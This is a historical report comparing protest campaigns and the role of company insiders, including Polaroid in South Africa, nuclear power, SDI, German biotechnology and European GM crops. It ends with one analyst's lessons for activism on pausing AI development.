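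On 3 February 1971 Hunter and Williams testified against Polaroid before a United Nations committee. At about the same time, activists forced their way on to the stage before Land was due to speak at a physics conference in New York. On 9 February a company memo warned employees that they could be fired for publicly supporting the boycott. On 10 February Polaroid suspended Hunter and Clyde Walton, who worked in sales, and two weeks later it fired them. *Polaroid Fires Workers* (Rubenzahl, 1971) quotes the memo and the suspension letters at length, though Rubenzahl supported the boycott. Polaroid had no union, so Hunter and Walton could appeal only to the company's own officers. Williams had already left, but accounts of his departure differ. Brown writes that he resigned in protest, whereas Jovonna Jones, a scholar of Black photography, relays the movement's claim that managers told him to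 keep quiet and then let him go.

The boycott gave Polaroid an easy justification for the dismissals, since few employers will keep paying someone who campaigns against their sales. It is less clear that militant tactics lost the movement support among other employees. By the movement's account, managers threatened Williams on 9 October, the day after the first rally and well before the boycott. Some colleagues became uneasy about being seen with him and Hunter, and others wondered why they should care about something 10,000 miles away. A black employee who worked at Polaroid from 1961 into the 1980s later told an interviewer that he had never heard of the group. Dissent puts the group's membership at no more than a handful, whereas employee petitions at Google later attracted thousands. Hunter thought in hindsight that they had been naive to expect the company to give way once its workers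 spoke out.

After the dismissals, the campaign was run mostly from outside Polaroid, and two defectors helped run it. They handed out leaflets at subway stairs, spoke in churches and burned a camera at headquarters. Polaroid declared its experiment a success after a year. Pay improved at Frank and Hirsch, its South African distributor, but South Africa's labour minister threatened to act if the firm put a black employee in charge of a white one.

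Another insider provided the evidence that ended the experiment. Indrus Naidoo had returned to his old job at Frank and Hirsch after serving ten years in prison for sabotage against apartheid. In 1975 he found that the distributor was still secretly supplying the government. He arranged for a copy of a delivery note to reach the American Committee on Africa, an anti-apartheid group. The note, which the magazine *Southern Africa* later printed, showed film going to the bureau that administered the passbooks. Publishing it at once would have endangered Naidoo, so the committee kept it for two years, until he had lost his job and gone into exile, and then gave it to *The Boston Globe*.

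Polaroid sent investigators, who confirmed the story. Frank and Hirsch had been billing the government through a Johannesburg drugstore and delivering the goods in unmarked cartons. On 21 November 1977 Polaroid decided to end its business in South Africa. GBH's *Say Brother; Polaroid in South Africa* calls Polaroid the first major American firm to leave for political reasons. Later accounts of a campaign can easily leave out an insider's part. Dissent's history, for example, credits the *Globe* reporter with the discovery and does not mention Naidoo.

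Naidoo's leak triggered the withdrawal. It was so damaging because Polaroid, under pressure from Hunter and Williams, had publicly promised in 1971 not to sell to the government. Without that promise, the delivery note would have shown a distributor making an ordinary sale. Insiders therefore mattered twice, six years apart, and in between a patient outside group kept the evidence and its source safe.

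Polaroid also had little revenue to lose by leaving. *Southern Africa* put its sales in South Africa at less than $5 million a year, while Rubenzahl gives its worldwide sales in 1969 as more than $500 million. The experiment was failing for other reasons as well. Steve Biko, a leader of the Black Consciousness movement, had recently died in police custody, and the government had banned the organisation through which Polaroid paid for black education. The campaign halted Polaroid's direct sales, although the company did not tell its distributors in other countries to stop supplying South Africa. Other companies continued Polaroid's approach after it withdrew. In March 1977, 12 multinationals had signed similar principles for improving conditions while they stayed, and this became the standard answer to demands that they leave.

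### Three engineers and Proposition 15

On 2 February 1976 three engineers resigned from the nuclear division of General Electric in San Jose, California, and called in the press. Gregory Minor had been responsible for designing many reactor safety and control systems, Richard Hubbard had designed control rooms, and Dale Bridenbaugh had led an industry group reviewing the devices that contain radiation. TIME's *The San Jose Three* reported that they planned to work full time for Proposition 15, an initiative on the state's June ballot to restrict nuclear power.

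In his resignation letter, Minor (1976) wrote that reactors, their fuel cycle and the storage of their waste were unsafe, and that nobody could prevent major accidents or sabotage. A serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama the year before had shaken his confidence in the kind of systems he designed. All three also worried about the spread of nuclear weapons, because India had tested a bomb and the United States planned to sell reactors abroad.

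The engineers said they had told their superiors about their doubts. General Electric replied that the engineers had never raised broad concerns about their work or nuclear power. TIME noted that they offered no new arguments at their press conference, and found the timing suspicious. All three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian group devoted to human relationships and reverence for life, and Bridenbaugh admitted that its classes and discussions might have "sensitized" them to the dangers.

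General Electric's supporters could use that connection to present the resignations as a political stunt, but it is also useful for understanding how campaigns win insiders. The three men seem to have changed their minds partly through long conversations outside work with people they trusted, before anyone asked them to act publicly. Three men from one foundation are a very small sample, though, and people who join such a group may already be inclined to doubt.

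Californians rejected Proposition 15 on 8 June by about two to one. The measure could have blocked new reactors and forced existing ones to cut their output. But the state had adopted three milder nuclear laws that same month. The most important barred new plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their high-level waste. No such method was ready, so the law amounted to a moratorium. Plants already under construction could continue, including Diablo Canyon, which opened in the 1980s.

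*In Memoriam*, an obituary of Bridenbaugh by Committee to Bridge the Gap, a group that had worked with him, says that the initiative campaign led to this law, which is still in force. That is plausible, because legislators who feared that the initiative might pass had good reason to offer voters something more moderate first. The engineers' contribution is harder to judge, because the initiative was already on the ballot when they resigned. They gave it publicity and made it harder to claim that only people who knew little about reactors feared them, but most voters still rejected it. The campaign nevertheless halted plans for further reactors in the state, at a time when rising costs were making utilities everywhere less keen to order them.

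### Seabrook and the construction unions

That summer, a campaign began at Seabrook, on the coast of New Hampshire, where a utility was starting to build two reactors. A town meeting had voted 768 to 632 against the plant in the spring, but Governor Meldrim Thomson urged the company to go ahead. *Civil Disobedience at Seabrook*, in The Harvard Crimson, reported that he said any state employee who opposed the plan should "resign his state job and go out and oppose ...".

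The Clamshell Alliance, a coalition of local New England groups, tried to stop construction mainly by occupying the site. On 1 August 1976 police arrested 18 people there. Three weeks later about 200 people walked on to the site, planted small trees and sang for 75 minutes before the arrests began, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Clamshell Alliance campaigns against Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant, New Hampshire, 1976-1989*. More than 2,000 came at the end of April 1977, and police arrested 1,414 of them.

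These tactics were confrontational, but the organisers tried not to frighten anyone. According to Clamshell Alliance's *Seabrook*, they gave all their plans for the 1977 occupation to the police, the National Guard and the utility in advance. The organisers thought violence would end any chance of talking to the people they hoped to win over.

Construction workers were among the hardest to win over, because the Clamshell Alliance wanted to abolish their jobs. An electrician hired to build Seabrook would lose that work if the protesters won, and a promise of jobs in solar energy would not replace his wages the next month. A control-room designer who left the nuclear industry, by contrast, could sell his expertise elsewhere, even to the industry's critics. The alliance's *Labor and the Clam* describes the building trades unions' support for nuclear power as "knee-jerk" and says that alliance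 members argued against it at state union conventions.

The Clamshell Alliance had a committee for outreach to labour, supported local strikes, trained nuclear workers in health and safety, and worked with a minority-owned construction company to show that solar building could create jobs. This outreach had its best result at Pilgrim, a working reactor in Plymouth, Massachusetts, where employees complained that managers often assigned them to high-radiation jobs. Clamshell members set up a picket line, and several hundred workers honoured it.

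The Pilgrim workers were defending their own health and did not have to agree that the plant should close, so they were allies on safety but perhaps not on abolishing nuclear power. The account also comes from the Clamshell Alliance, which had good reason to remember its outreach favourably. Still, if several hundred nuclear workers would respect a Clamshell picket, the occupations at Seabrook had not made such workers unwilling to cooperate with the group.

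So the movement probably did lose allies over jobs, but mainly because of what it demanded. The building trades supported nuclear power in general, not just where protesters had climbed a fence, so politer methods might not have changed their position much. Later tactics may have made things worse. NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance* describes how the alliance split in 1978 over whether to accept the state attorney general's offer of a lawful demonstration. An offshoot, the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, then planned to occupy the site indefinitely from October 1979 to stop construction. Physically preventing construction workers from doing their jobs would probably have made them less willing to listen to concerns about radiation.

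The utility finished one reactor, which began commercial operation in 1990, and cancelled the other. This report classes the project as delayed and modified. The occupations were only one possible cause. High interest rates and weak demand for electricity hurt the utility, which went bankrupt in 1988. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, neighbouring Massachusetts refused to cooperate on evacuation plans. In 1977, TIME's *The Siege of Seabrook* quoted Daniel Ford, the director of the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of nuclear power. He compared the protest to beating a dead horse because, he said, the industry had already come to a halt.

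### The pledge against missile defence

Seabrook's builders needed the work, but a physics professor with other funding could turn down a grant much more easily. In 1983 President Reagan announced research into a shield against nuclear missiles, much of it based in space. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", began recruiting university scientists energetically in the spring of 1985. It received about 3,000 inquiries, and its officials called the academic response "immediate and overwhelming".

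Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". The organisers were trying to withhold their reputations as well as their labour. In the text, which the American Physical Society (APS) has reproduced, they explained that researchers who took the money would lend their universities' names to a programme of dubious scientific validity, at a time when its managers wanted prestigious institutions involved to help win over Congress.

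The pledge's organisers collected signatures quickly. By October 1985 the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and at 12 of them most of the physics faculty had signed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). Physics Today reported that by May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, with majorities in 59 physics departments. In the country's top 20 physics departments, 57% of the faculty had signed. The organisers could ask colleagues in their own departments directly, whereas Szilard had collected seventy signatures in Chicago in 1945, when the Army controlled who could read his petition.

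Most of the signers did not work for the programme, so they were potential recruits rather than insider allies. Some people closer to it also objected. In June 1986 current and former scientists and engineers at government and industrial laboratories published *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress*. They wrote that the administration had given a false impression of almost unanimous support for SDI. Peter Hagelstein, who had designed the X-ray laser that helped to inspire the programme, resigned from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. Unlike those who resigned at the San Jose press conference, he avoided publicity. He sold his house, told the laboratory that he had flu and went into hiding, according to The Scientist's *So They Say*.

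The pledge had little effect as a refusal of labour. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* quoted a spokesman as saying that SDI's university office had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only 10% of them. If that is right, the office could have lost half its applicants and still had five proposals for every one it could fund. James Ionson, the SDI office's chief scientist, added that most signers worked in fields the programme did not need. Ionson had an obvious interest in saying this, but Lisbeth Gronlund, a Cornell physics student and one of the organisers, also conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work. The pledge did not meet Belfield's condition for bargaining power, that the employer should suffer if talks fail. Companies and government laboratories did most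 of the research in any case.

The pledge did more to damage the programme's reputation. SDI's managers could no longer easily show Congress that leading universities supported them, as they had hoped to do. A rival committee in favour of the research attracted around 90 scientists, including Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, according to Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics*. The pledge also made at least one potential ally uncomfortable. Jack Ruina had deep concerns about SDI, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution about restricting university research or putting pressure on colleagues. Junior researchers can feel pressure to sign a voluntary pledge when most of their department has signed.

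Critics hoped that Congress would slow SDI's funding, and it did give the programme less than Reagan requested. For the 1986 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked for about $3.7 billion and received about $2.8 billion. For 1987, the first budget Congress settled after the pledge had gathered most of its signatures, the Pentagon asked for about $4.8 billion and received $3.2 billion. Funding then levelled off at around $3.6 billion a year until 1990. The programme therefore kept growing for several years, but much more slowly than its managers had planned.

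The larger cut in 1987 is consistent with the scientists having had some influence, but Congress had already cut the 1985 request by about a fifth, from $1.8 billion to $1.4 billion, in the autumn before the pledge existed. A law of December 1985 had also put Congress under pressure to reduce the federal deficit, and many members disliked SDI because it threatened arms control treaties with the Soviet Union. The scientists probably made it easier for sceptical members to vote for cuts they already had reasons to want.

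## German drug companies and a movement without allies inside, 1980–1990

Most of the campaigns described so far had at least a few people with inside knowledge on their side, but the West German movement against genetic engineering had no allies in the drug companies it opposed. Yet some of those companies put off biotechnology projects, moved them abroad or spent the money on other things. In *From Streets to Suites*, Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009) tried to explain how protest could change decisions in companies where it had apparently persuaded nobody.

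In the late 1970s, Hoechst and Boehringer Mannheim began working on genetic engineering, which let companies grow bacteria or animal cells that produced human proteins such as insulin. In the early 1980s, German companies and researchers applied for more biotechnology patents per head than their American counterparts. But by the early 1990s, Hoechst had a $37 million plant idle in Frankfurt, and Bayer was late with a plant in Wuppertal that was to make a protein for haemophiliacs. Some smaller German companies had overtaken them.

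Weber and his colleagues studied six companies that made up about 80% of the research-intensive part of the industry: Bayer, BASF, Hoechst, Schering, Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim. They concentrated on 1980 to 1990, before a federal law on genetic engineering took effect, to see what protest did to companies without the help of legislation. They collected 295 newspaper articles, nine hours of television debates and documentaries, company reports, activists' newsletters and several internal documents about biotechnology decisions. They also interviewed 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists who had taken part in the events, most of them for more than two hours.

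### A movement with nobody inside

Many activists objected to genetic engineering in principle, as well as to particular factories. Environmentalists argued that bacteria altered to produce insulin might escape and do irreversible damage. They compared the danger to that of nuclear power, and the comparison became more powerful after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Women's groups and religious conservatives saw a threat to human dignity, and some described genetic counselling as a continuation of Nazi eugenics. The Green Party, which entered the federal parliament in 1983, took up the cause. *Gentechnik und die Max-Planck-Gesellschaft* (von Schwerin, Klassen and Brandt, 2023) describes the West German debate of the 1980s as exceptionally polarised compared with those in the United States and other western European countries.

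The activists gave residents ready-made forms for objecting to new plants, sued companies over breaches of procedure, and bought a few shares so they could challenge managers at annual meetings. They also handed out leaflets and called public meetings in the towns around the plants, and sympathetic teachers criticised biotechnology in class. One activist told the researchers that companies "probably sometimes got a harsher treatment than they deserved". The activist explained that university laboratories raised some of the same issues, but that a factory was a much better place to protest.

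Neither executives nor company scientists took up the movement's cause. The companies' public relations departments organised the counterattack, and their scientists debated the activists. Workers and labour leaders, who had some influence through works councils (elected bodies that represent employees), saw the activists as a threat to jobs, much as the building trades did at Seabrook. Customers gave the movement no help either. Doctors largely decided which medicines people took, and genetically engineered drugs from abroad were already on sale in Germany with little controversy.

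The movement had scientists, but they worked outside the drug companies. Biologists at the Öko-Institut, a think tank founded by opponents of nuclear energy in 1977, wrote expert reports for courts and politicians. According to von Schwerin and colleagues, some employees of the Max Planck Society, a large public research organisation, sympathised with the alternative movements of the time, although the society itself kept its distance. These experts gave the campaign credibility, but they could not object in a Hoechst board meeting or warn activists what the company was planning.

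Some company scientists had doubts about safety. The manager of one production plant recalled an early debate among his staff about cell cultures that might carry viral material, which is hard to contain. A campaign for stricter containment might have won over a few of these people. A movement that compared their field to Nazi eugenics probably had a much harder time recruiting them, but the study did not test whether a milder message would have worked.

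### Hoechst's insulin plant

Hoechst planned to make human insulin in Frankfurt with altered bacteria and had hoped to reach full production by the mid-1980s. In 1985 the Greens joined a coalition government in Hesse, the state that includes Frankfurt, and their leader, Joschka Fischer, became environment minister. His ministry revoked and blocked permits for Hoechst's biotechnology plants, and a later government restored the permits.

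In October 1987 Hoechst received permission for the second of the project's three stages. Williams reported in *Biotech Plant Draws Fire In Germany* that the state administrator's office soon reversed the decision and ordered a delay. Several hundred citizens had formally objected, and officials wanted to study a 20-page document from an environmental group. Hoechst's chairman, Wolfgang Hilger, called the setback "terrifying" and "ridiculous".

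Officials also disagreed among themselves. Three Green members of parliament, Hensel, Garbe and Rust, recounted in *Beherrschbarkeit der Umwelt- und Gesundheitsgefahren gentechnischer Produktionsanlagen, Laboratorien und gentechnisch hergestellter Produkte* (1990) that the permit office had demanded a higher safety standard for the plant than the national commission on biological safety thought necessary. Then, in November 1989, a high court in Hesse ordered Hoechst to stop building at once. Citizens had sued the company, and the court agreed with them that nobody could build or run such a plant until parliament specifically allowed gene technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *P.M. BRIEFING : W. German Gene Plant Blocked*.

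Parliament passed a law the following year. Hoechst began trial operation in January 1993 and got its production permit in mid-1994, according to Dolata (1994), a study of the German drug industry's biotechnology strategies in *Internationales Innovationsmanagement*. The Genetic Literacy Project, a pro-biotechnology advocacy site, dates the insulin's final clearance to 1998, perhaps because it counts a later approval. Either date put Hoechst about a decade or more behind its original hopes. The campaign had delayed the project but not stopped it. Insulin production in Frankfurt later grew, and Hoechst's successor, Aventis, completed its third insulin plant there in early 2003, according to Pharmaceutical Technology.

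Residents, a sympathetic minister and a court caused this delay without needing help from Hoechst's employees. Weber and his colleagues then asked how such delays, and the hostility behind them, affected the people inside the companies who wanted biotechnology to succeed.

### How protest weakened the champions

A new technology needs a champion to persuade other executives to fund it ahead of their own projects. Boehringer Mannheim's champion was Curt Engelhorn, its chief executive and one of its family owners, who thought a biotechnological revolution was inevitable. Hoechst's was Hans-Georg Gareis, who ran its drug business. Champions could start some exploratory research on their own authority, but they needed the top executives' agreement to build a factory or buy another company.

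Protest made such agreement harder to get. An executive who kept pressing for biotechnology risked looking besieged and distracted from the rest of the business. One interviewee said that opposition had delayed a high-volume product for several years, which "didn't exactly help the pharma unit look any better" compared with the company's other divisions. Executives also want several things from their colleagues, and backing an unpopular cause can use up the goodwill they need to get the rest.

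Scientists felt the pressure outside work. A former head of research recalled that some of his staff did not tell their children what they worked on, because the children's teachers would criticise them. Kellogg Insight's *The Fall of German Biotech* (2011) presents a similar story as one scientist's own account, but in the published study the manager tells it about his staff. Other scientists were sure their work was safe but disliked having people think it immoral.

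The protests also gave arguments to people who opposed biotechnology for their own reasons. Earlier drug research relied on organic chemistry, but biotechnology needed molecular biologists and geneticists, so some established chemists feared for their standing and careers. Executives from the chemicals divisions, who competed with the drugs division for money and promotion, could now cite the public's ethical worries alongside their business objections, whether or not they shared those worries. Sharon Gilad, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, calls the threat to a firm's reputation "a sword in the hands" of these internal rivals.

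Finally, protest made investment in biotechnology look riskier. One drug executive gave the researchers a rule of thumb for a product's lifetime return. A 50% overrun in development spending cuts the return by 10%, a 50% overrun in production spending cuts it by 15%, and launching a year late cuts it by 30%. Delay cuts the return most because competitors may reach the market first and because the patent keeps running before the product goes on sale.

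Expecting a delay was enough to affect executives' decisions. If they thought a one-year delay was as likely as not, a biotechnology project's expected return fell from 100 to 85. That would still be better than a chemicals project with a safe return of, say, 80. But if the chance of delay rose above two in three, biotechnology's expected return would drop below 80, and an executive with no opinion about genetic engineering would choose the chemicals project. The interviewee gave no figure for longer delays, but if each extra year took away 30% of what remained, a four-year delay would leave 24.

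Champions could respond by making their forecasts more optimistic. The head of drug research at one diversified company admitted that the only way to justify an investment in Germany was to "fudge the calculations". He said this sometimes worked, but it damaged credibility when the forecasts repeatedly proved wrong.

### Why some companies resisted better

The same movement affected some companies much more than others. Hoechst and Bayer entered biotechnology early but did badly at turning it into products, while the two Boehringers did better.

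| | Hoechst | Bayer | Boehringer Mannheim | Boehringer Ingelheim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure to protest, mid to late 1980s | High | High | Low | Low |
| Main business | Chemicals, drugs and other products | Chemicals, drugs and other products | Drugs | Drugs |
| Board members with a medical, pharmaceutical or biochemical background, 1985–1989 | 17% | 9% | 49% | 65% |
| Board members with a background in chemistry, 1985–1989 | 40% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
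| Time to approve a biotechnology plant | Four years or more (Frankfurt) | No figure in the study | A few months (Penzberg) | No figure in the study |
| Success with biotechnology products, 1980–2000 | Lower | Lower | Higher | Higher |

Protest was strongest in large cities and university towns, including Frankfurt, near Hoechst, and Cologne, near Bayer. These places had networks of activists left over from the student movement and the campaign against nuclear power. The Boehringer companies operated mostly in more conservative places, where state governments were also less likely to change hands. The approval times fit this pattern, and those for BASF and another drug company, Grünenthal, fell in between at a year or two. But Boehringer Mannheim was expanding an existing site in Bavaria, which was probably easier to approve than Hoechst's new insulin plant would have been anywhere.

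The boards' make-up affected how executives reacted to the risk. Of the six companies' 81 board members from 1982 to 1989, 55 held a doctorate in science or medicine, so few boards lacked scientific knowledge. But many of the scientists at Hoechst and Bayer were chemists. They compared biotechnology with every other use of the company's money, including chemicals. A former Hoechst executive remembered colleagues asking why they should wait ten years for uncertain profits when a chemical product could make money in two or three. A company that made only drugs had fewer alternatives. Its executives saw biotechnology as the future of their industry and mostly compared one biotechnology project with another.

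Hilger bought a large ceramics business soon after he became Hoechst's chief executive in 1985. In 1988, according to the study, Hoechst's board decided to make its future biotechnology investments outside Germany to avoid expensive delays and bad press. The same year, Bayer set up production in Berkeley, California, and BASF chose the Boston area for its main future biotechnology research centre.

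Hoechst and Bayer faced strong protest and also had other businesses to invest in, while the Boehringers had little of either, so the comparison cannot show how much each factor contributed. Schering's case comes closest to separating the two. The company was based in Berlin, a centre of the protests, and mostly avoided commercial biotechnology while it still had large chemicals businesses. New managers took over in 1989, began selling those businesses, and in 1990 bought two American biotechnology companies. Schering then did well, although the protests in Berlin had continued. This suggests a committed board can withstand considerable hostility. But as Dolata notes, one of the American companies had developed Schering's first genetically engineered drug, so Schering had partly avoided the hostility by buying the drug's developer.

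### Demoralising insiders and winning them

The German movement made some insiders less willing to fight for biotechnology, which is different from making them want to stop it. "It was not about caving in or winning," Weber told Kellogg Insight. A demoralised scientist stops volunteering for a project, or an executive doesn't answer a colleague's doubts, whereas an insider ally tries to change what the company does.

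The two kinds of people would also react differently if the company moved the work. The former head of research said his company had built a laboratory in the United States and sent German scientists there. When they came home, they did not want to work on biotechnology in Germany. They had evidently been willing to do it in America, where their neighbours did not object. Someone who believed the work was dangerous would have objected in both countries.

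Demoralising people therefore suits a campaign to slow one project in one place. It is less useful against a whole technology, because a company can move the work to staff who feel no such pressure. It also leaves campaigners ignorant of the company's plans. A Hoechst employee who shared the movement's aims might have told activists about the board's decision to invest abroad, or organised colleagues to oppose it.

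In return, the movement did not have to soften its demands to please anyone inside the company. It could influence executives who rejected everything it stood for, because worry about a delayed permit or a quarrel with the chemicals division was enough to sway them. The study does not show whether the harsh tactics drove away potential allies. Activists made little visible effort to recruit company staff, though critical scientists organised conferences that made their case harder for corporate researchers to dismiss.

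### How far to trust the explanation

Six companies are too few to rule out coincidence, and each had its own history. Weber and his colleagues considered several other explanations and argue that timing of entry does not account for the differences. Hoechst, Bayer and both Boehringers started early, but only the Boehringers succeeded. Of the two that started late, Schering succeeded and BASF failed. Lack of know-how does not explain the pattern either, since Hoechst and Bayer held more biotechnology patents than most of the German and American drug companies in the comparison.

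Germany had no real venture capital for biotechnology in these years, and so no start-ups to compete with the established companies. This may explain much of Germany's lag behind the United States, where start-ups led, but it doesn't easily explain why Boehringer Mannheim did better than Hoechst, since both worked under the same conditions.

Dolata offers a more serious challenge, because he found ordinary business reasons for several of the setbacks that the study links to protest. Bayer had bought two American drug companies in the 1970s, and one of them already made the blood-clotting protein for haemophiliacs in Berkeley by older methods, so it was natural to make the genetically engineered version there too. Hoechst's subsidiary in Marburg had a permit from late 1990 to make EPO, a drug for kidney patients, but the plant stood idle because the subsidiary had bought its licence from one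 American firm and the patent belonged to another. BASF had a plant and a permit for a cancer drug, but gave up on the drug in 1993 because it had serious side effects and worked less well than hoped.

Dolata also disagrees with Weber and his colleagues about Boehringer Ingelheim. They count it as an early starter, while he describes a fairly late entry through a 5% stake in the American company Genentech in 1985. By 1994 Boehringer's only genetically engineered product was one it made under licence from Genentech. If Dolata is right, Boehringer's success is weaker evidence that it could resist protest at home.

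The two accounts of where companies put their money are easier to reconcile. Weber and his colleagues argue that companies under pressure looked first for solutions close at hand, and Bayer already had an American subsidiary. Protest may have helped to decide the timing of Bayer's expansion abroad, with the location determined by its earlier purchases. Hoechst is harder to explain, because in 1989, a year after its board reportedly decided to invest abroad, Hilger publicly praised Germany's scientific base as a clear advantage for gene technology. He may have been trying to reassure politicians, or the decision may have been less firm than interviewees remembered.

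The interviews also have a weakness, because people were recalling decisions from the 1980s for a study published in 2009. An executive whose company fell behind has a reason to blame protesters for his own misjudgements. Another, who insisted that drug companies were used to attacks and that public sentiment did not normally affect their decisions, also had a reason to say so. The researchers could check such memories against newspapers and documents, but these sources are better evidence that a permit was late than of why a board lost interest. The evidence that protest delayed plants is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduced executives' support for biotechnology. The second claim is still plausible, because people from different companies described similar pressures.

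The law of 1990 also limited the movement's gains. It regulated genetic engineering but permitted most of what activists had opposed, and it threatened one of their best tools, objecting in permit procedures. Hensel and colleagues, who opposed the government's draft, wrote that it would reduce the public's part in these procedures. They added that since September 1988, objectors had persuaded officials to break off all three procedures begun under the existing rules, because the companies' documents were inadequate. Clearer rules also made delays easier to predict, which removed some of the uncertainty that had weakened the champions.

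Some effects lasted longer. After the legislation, Bayer's chief executive called it "illusory" to expect the company's biotechnology research to return to Germany. Bayer had spread research, production and marketing across several American units that had little experience of working together, and the study found that its German scientists cited those units' patents unusually rarely. By moving abroad, Bayer had avoided the protesters but made it harder to turn discoveries into products. The movement had achieved a modest success by slowing some large companies and changing where they worked, but genetically engineered medicines continued to reach German patients. By the early 1990s the activists had turned their attention to genetically modified food.

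## Campaigns against genetically modified crops and an animal-testing company, 1996–2014

European activists had much more success against genetically modified food than the German movement had against genetically engineered drugs, though neither had known allies inside the companies. Opponents of modified crops largely ignored the seed companies' staff. From 1999 a British campaign tried to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, which tested drugs and chemicals on animals. It also had no help from the company's employees, and some of its supporters threatened and attacked them.

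### How Europe stopped approving modified crops

Shipments of genetically modified crops began arriving in Europe in 1996, including soya that the American company Monsanto had altered to survive its weedkiller, Roundup. Campaigners wanted to keep such crops out of European fields and shops. A writer in The Conversation recalls asking someone from Monsanto around then why the company let its opponents cast it as a villain. "It never occurred to us that anybody would be interested in plant breeding," he replied. Ann Foster, a Monsanto spokeswoman, told British campaigners that "people will have Roundup Ready soya, whether they like it or not", according to The Nation's *The Politics of Food*.

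Public opposition to genetically modified crops rose between 1996 and 1999 from 33% to 51% in Britain, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece, according to Charlie Harrison's post *Go Mobilize?*, which draws lessons for protests against AI. The crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease, in March 1996 and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which became news in February 1997, also alarmed people, though neither involved modified crops. *If You Plant It, They Will Come*, published in Sociology Lens, argues that BSE made Britons doubt whether the state was being open with them, so they trusted official assurances about modified food less.

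The protests were small. Harrison found none in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people, but groups got plenty of coverage by blocking ships or occupying Monsanto's offices dressed as superheroes. Others destroyed trial crops, often in secret, to make further trials too expensive. Extra security for one British wheat trial cost £180,000. The number of European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though crop destruction was not the only cause, since companies also had less reason to test crops they might never be allowed to sell.

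Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, pressured supermarkets with leaflets and publicity. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, dropped genetically modified ingredients in March 1998, and other large chains and food manufacturers had done the same by spring 1999. European Sources Online lists Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, Carrefour and Superquinn among the retailers that responded to shoppers' concerns.

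Schurman argues in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* that the industry's structure was a primary reason for the movement's success. Monsanto sold seed to farmers and did not need shoppers' approval. But the farmers' harvest passed through traders and manufacturers to supermarkets, which competed for the same customers and could buy unmodified soya instead. The modification gave shoppers no visible benefit, so a supermarket chain lost little by dropping modified ingredients and risked losing customers if a rival dropped them first. Once the supermarkets had stopped buying these ingredients, farmers who planted modified seed could not be sure of a buyer.

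Some governments had acted before the shops did. Austria banned modified maize in defiance of the European Commission, the EU's executive. In April 1998 the Austrian parliament passed a law that let neighbours of a proposed planting site, and the mayors of nearby villages, take part in legal action against it. IATP's *In Europe, Consumers Think Twice* reports that the law also added ecologists and entomologists to the scientific panel that approved sites. Green parties joined coalition governments in France and Germany. In Britain, English Nature, the government's own conservation agency, produced a report on the crops, and in November 1999 the government announced a three-year moratorium on growing them commercially while it tested their effects on the countryside, according to the NZ Herald.

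New crops also needed EU approval, which a minority of governments could block. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any more, and the result was a de facto moratorium. Accounts of its dates differ, but about 1998 to 2004 seems the best estimate. Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight* counted three years of it by February 2001, when the European Parliament voted for rules meant to end it. Harrison dates it from 1999 to 2002, while Tiberghien and Papic (2006) begin the post-moratorium period in 2004.

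The campaign's allies outside the seed companies did much of what insiders might have done. English Nature and other sceptical scientists gave the campaign credibility, and ministers could object where the decisions were made. Supermarkets withheld their business, which hurt Monsanto more than a few resignations would have, and some farmers joined the campaign. None of these allies could report Monsanto's plans, but that mattered less because the crops needed public permits and grew in open fields.

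The campaign delayed new modified crops in the EU for about six years and almost halted their cultivation there. *The interplay between societal concerns and the regulatory frame on GM crops* (2007) attributes the moratorium partly to public opposition and describes how officials then kept revising the rules to slow the loss of public and market confidence. By 2018, European farmers grew less than 100,000 hectares of modified crops a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. World plantings still grew from 4 million acres in 1996 to more than 100 million in 2000, and Europe continued to import modified crops.

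### Harrison's lessons for campaigns against AI

Harrison asked whether protests could bring about a US pause in AI development within about five years. He surveyed six historians and spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of genetically modified crops, but only about ten hours applying the lessons to AI. He disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests.

In a companion piece, *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), Harrison estimated that protests had raised the chance of Europe's moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. He first defined this figure as 100% minus the chance of a moratorium without protests, which wrongly assumed that the protests had made it certain. If the chance was 30% without protests and 70% with them, the protests added 40 points, but his first formula gives 70. He corrected the definition after a reader pointed out the error. The estimate is still one person's judgement,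 and he acknowledged that causes are hard to establish in such cases.

Harrison found some encouragement for AI protesters in the crop campaign, because small groups had beaten a rich industry even though Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998. But the crop protesters had sympathetic parties in government, and in 2023 he could find no party in power that wanted to pause AI. He considered the lack of such a party the main obstacle.

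He also doubted that consumer pressure could stop AI development. AI companies were willing to lose money for years, they gave away many of their models, and people used AI for too many things to boycott it easily. An AI company doesn't depend on a few supermarkets that can switch to another ingredient. Harrison thought consumer campaigns might still push companies into better safety policies.

Harrison's advice on messages is harder to reconcile with keeping insider allies. Crop protesters named a culprit, with slogans such as "Monsatan", and he urged AI protesters to do the same. He thought that talk of future risks rarely moves the public, but that people get angry when a few executives decide for everyone. An engineer who partly agrees with the protesters may take such a slogan as an accusation against her. Harrison acknowledged that gentler messages were less likely to alienate allies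 inside the technology companies, but he preferred to reach the public through anger.

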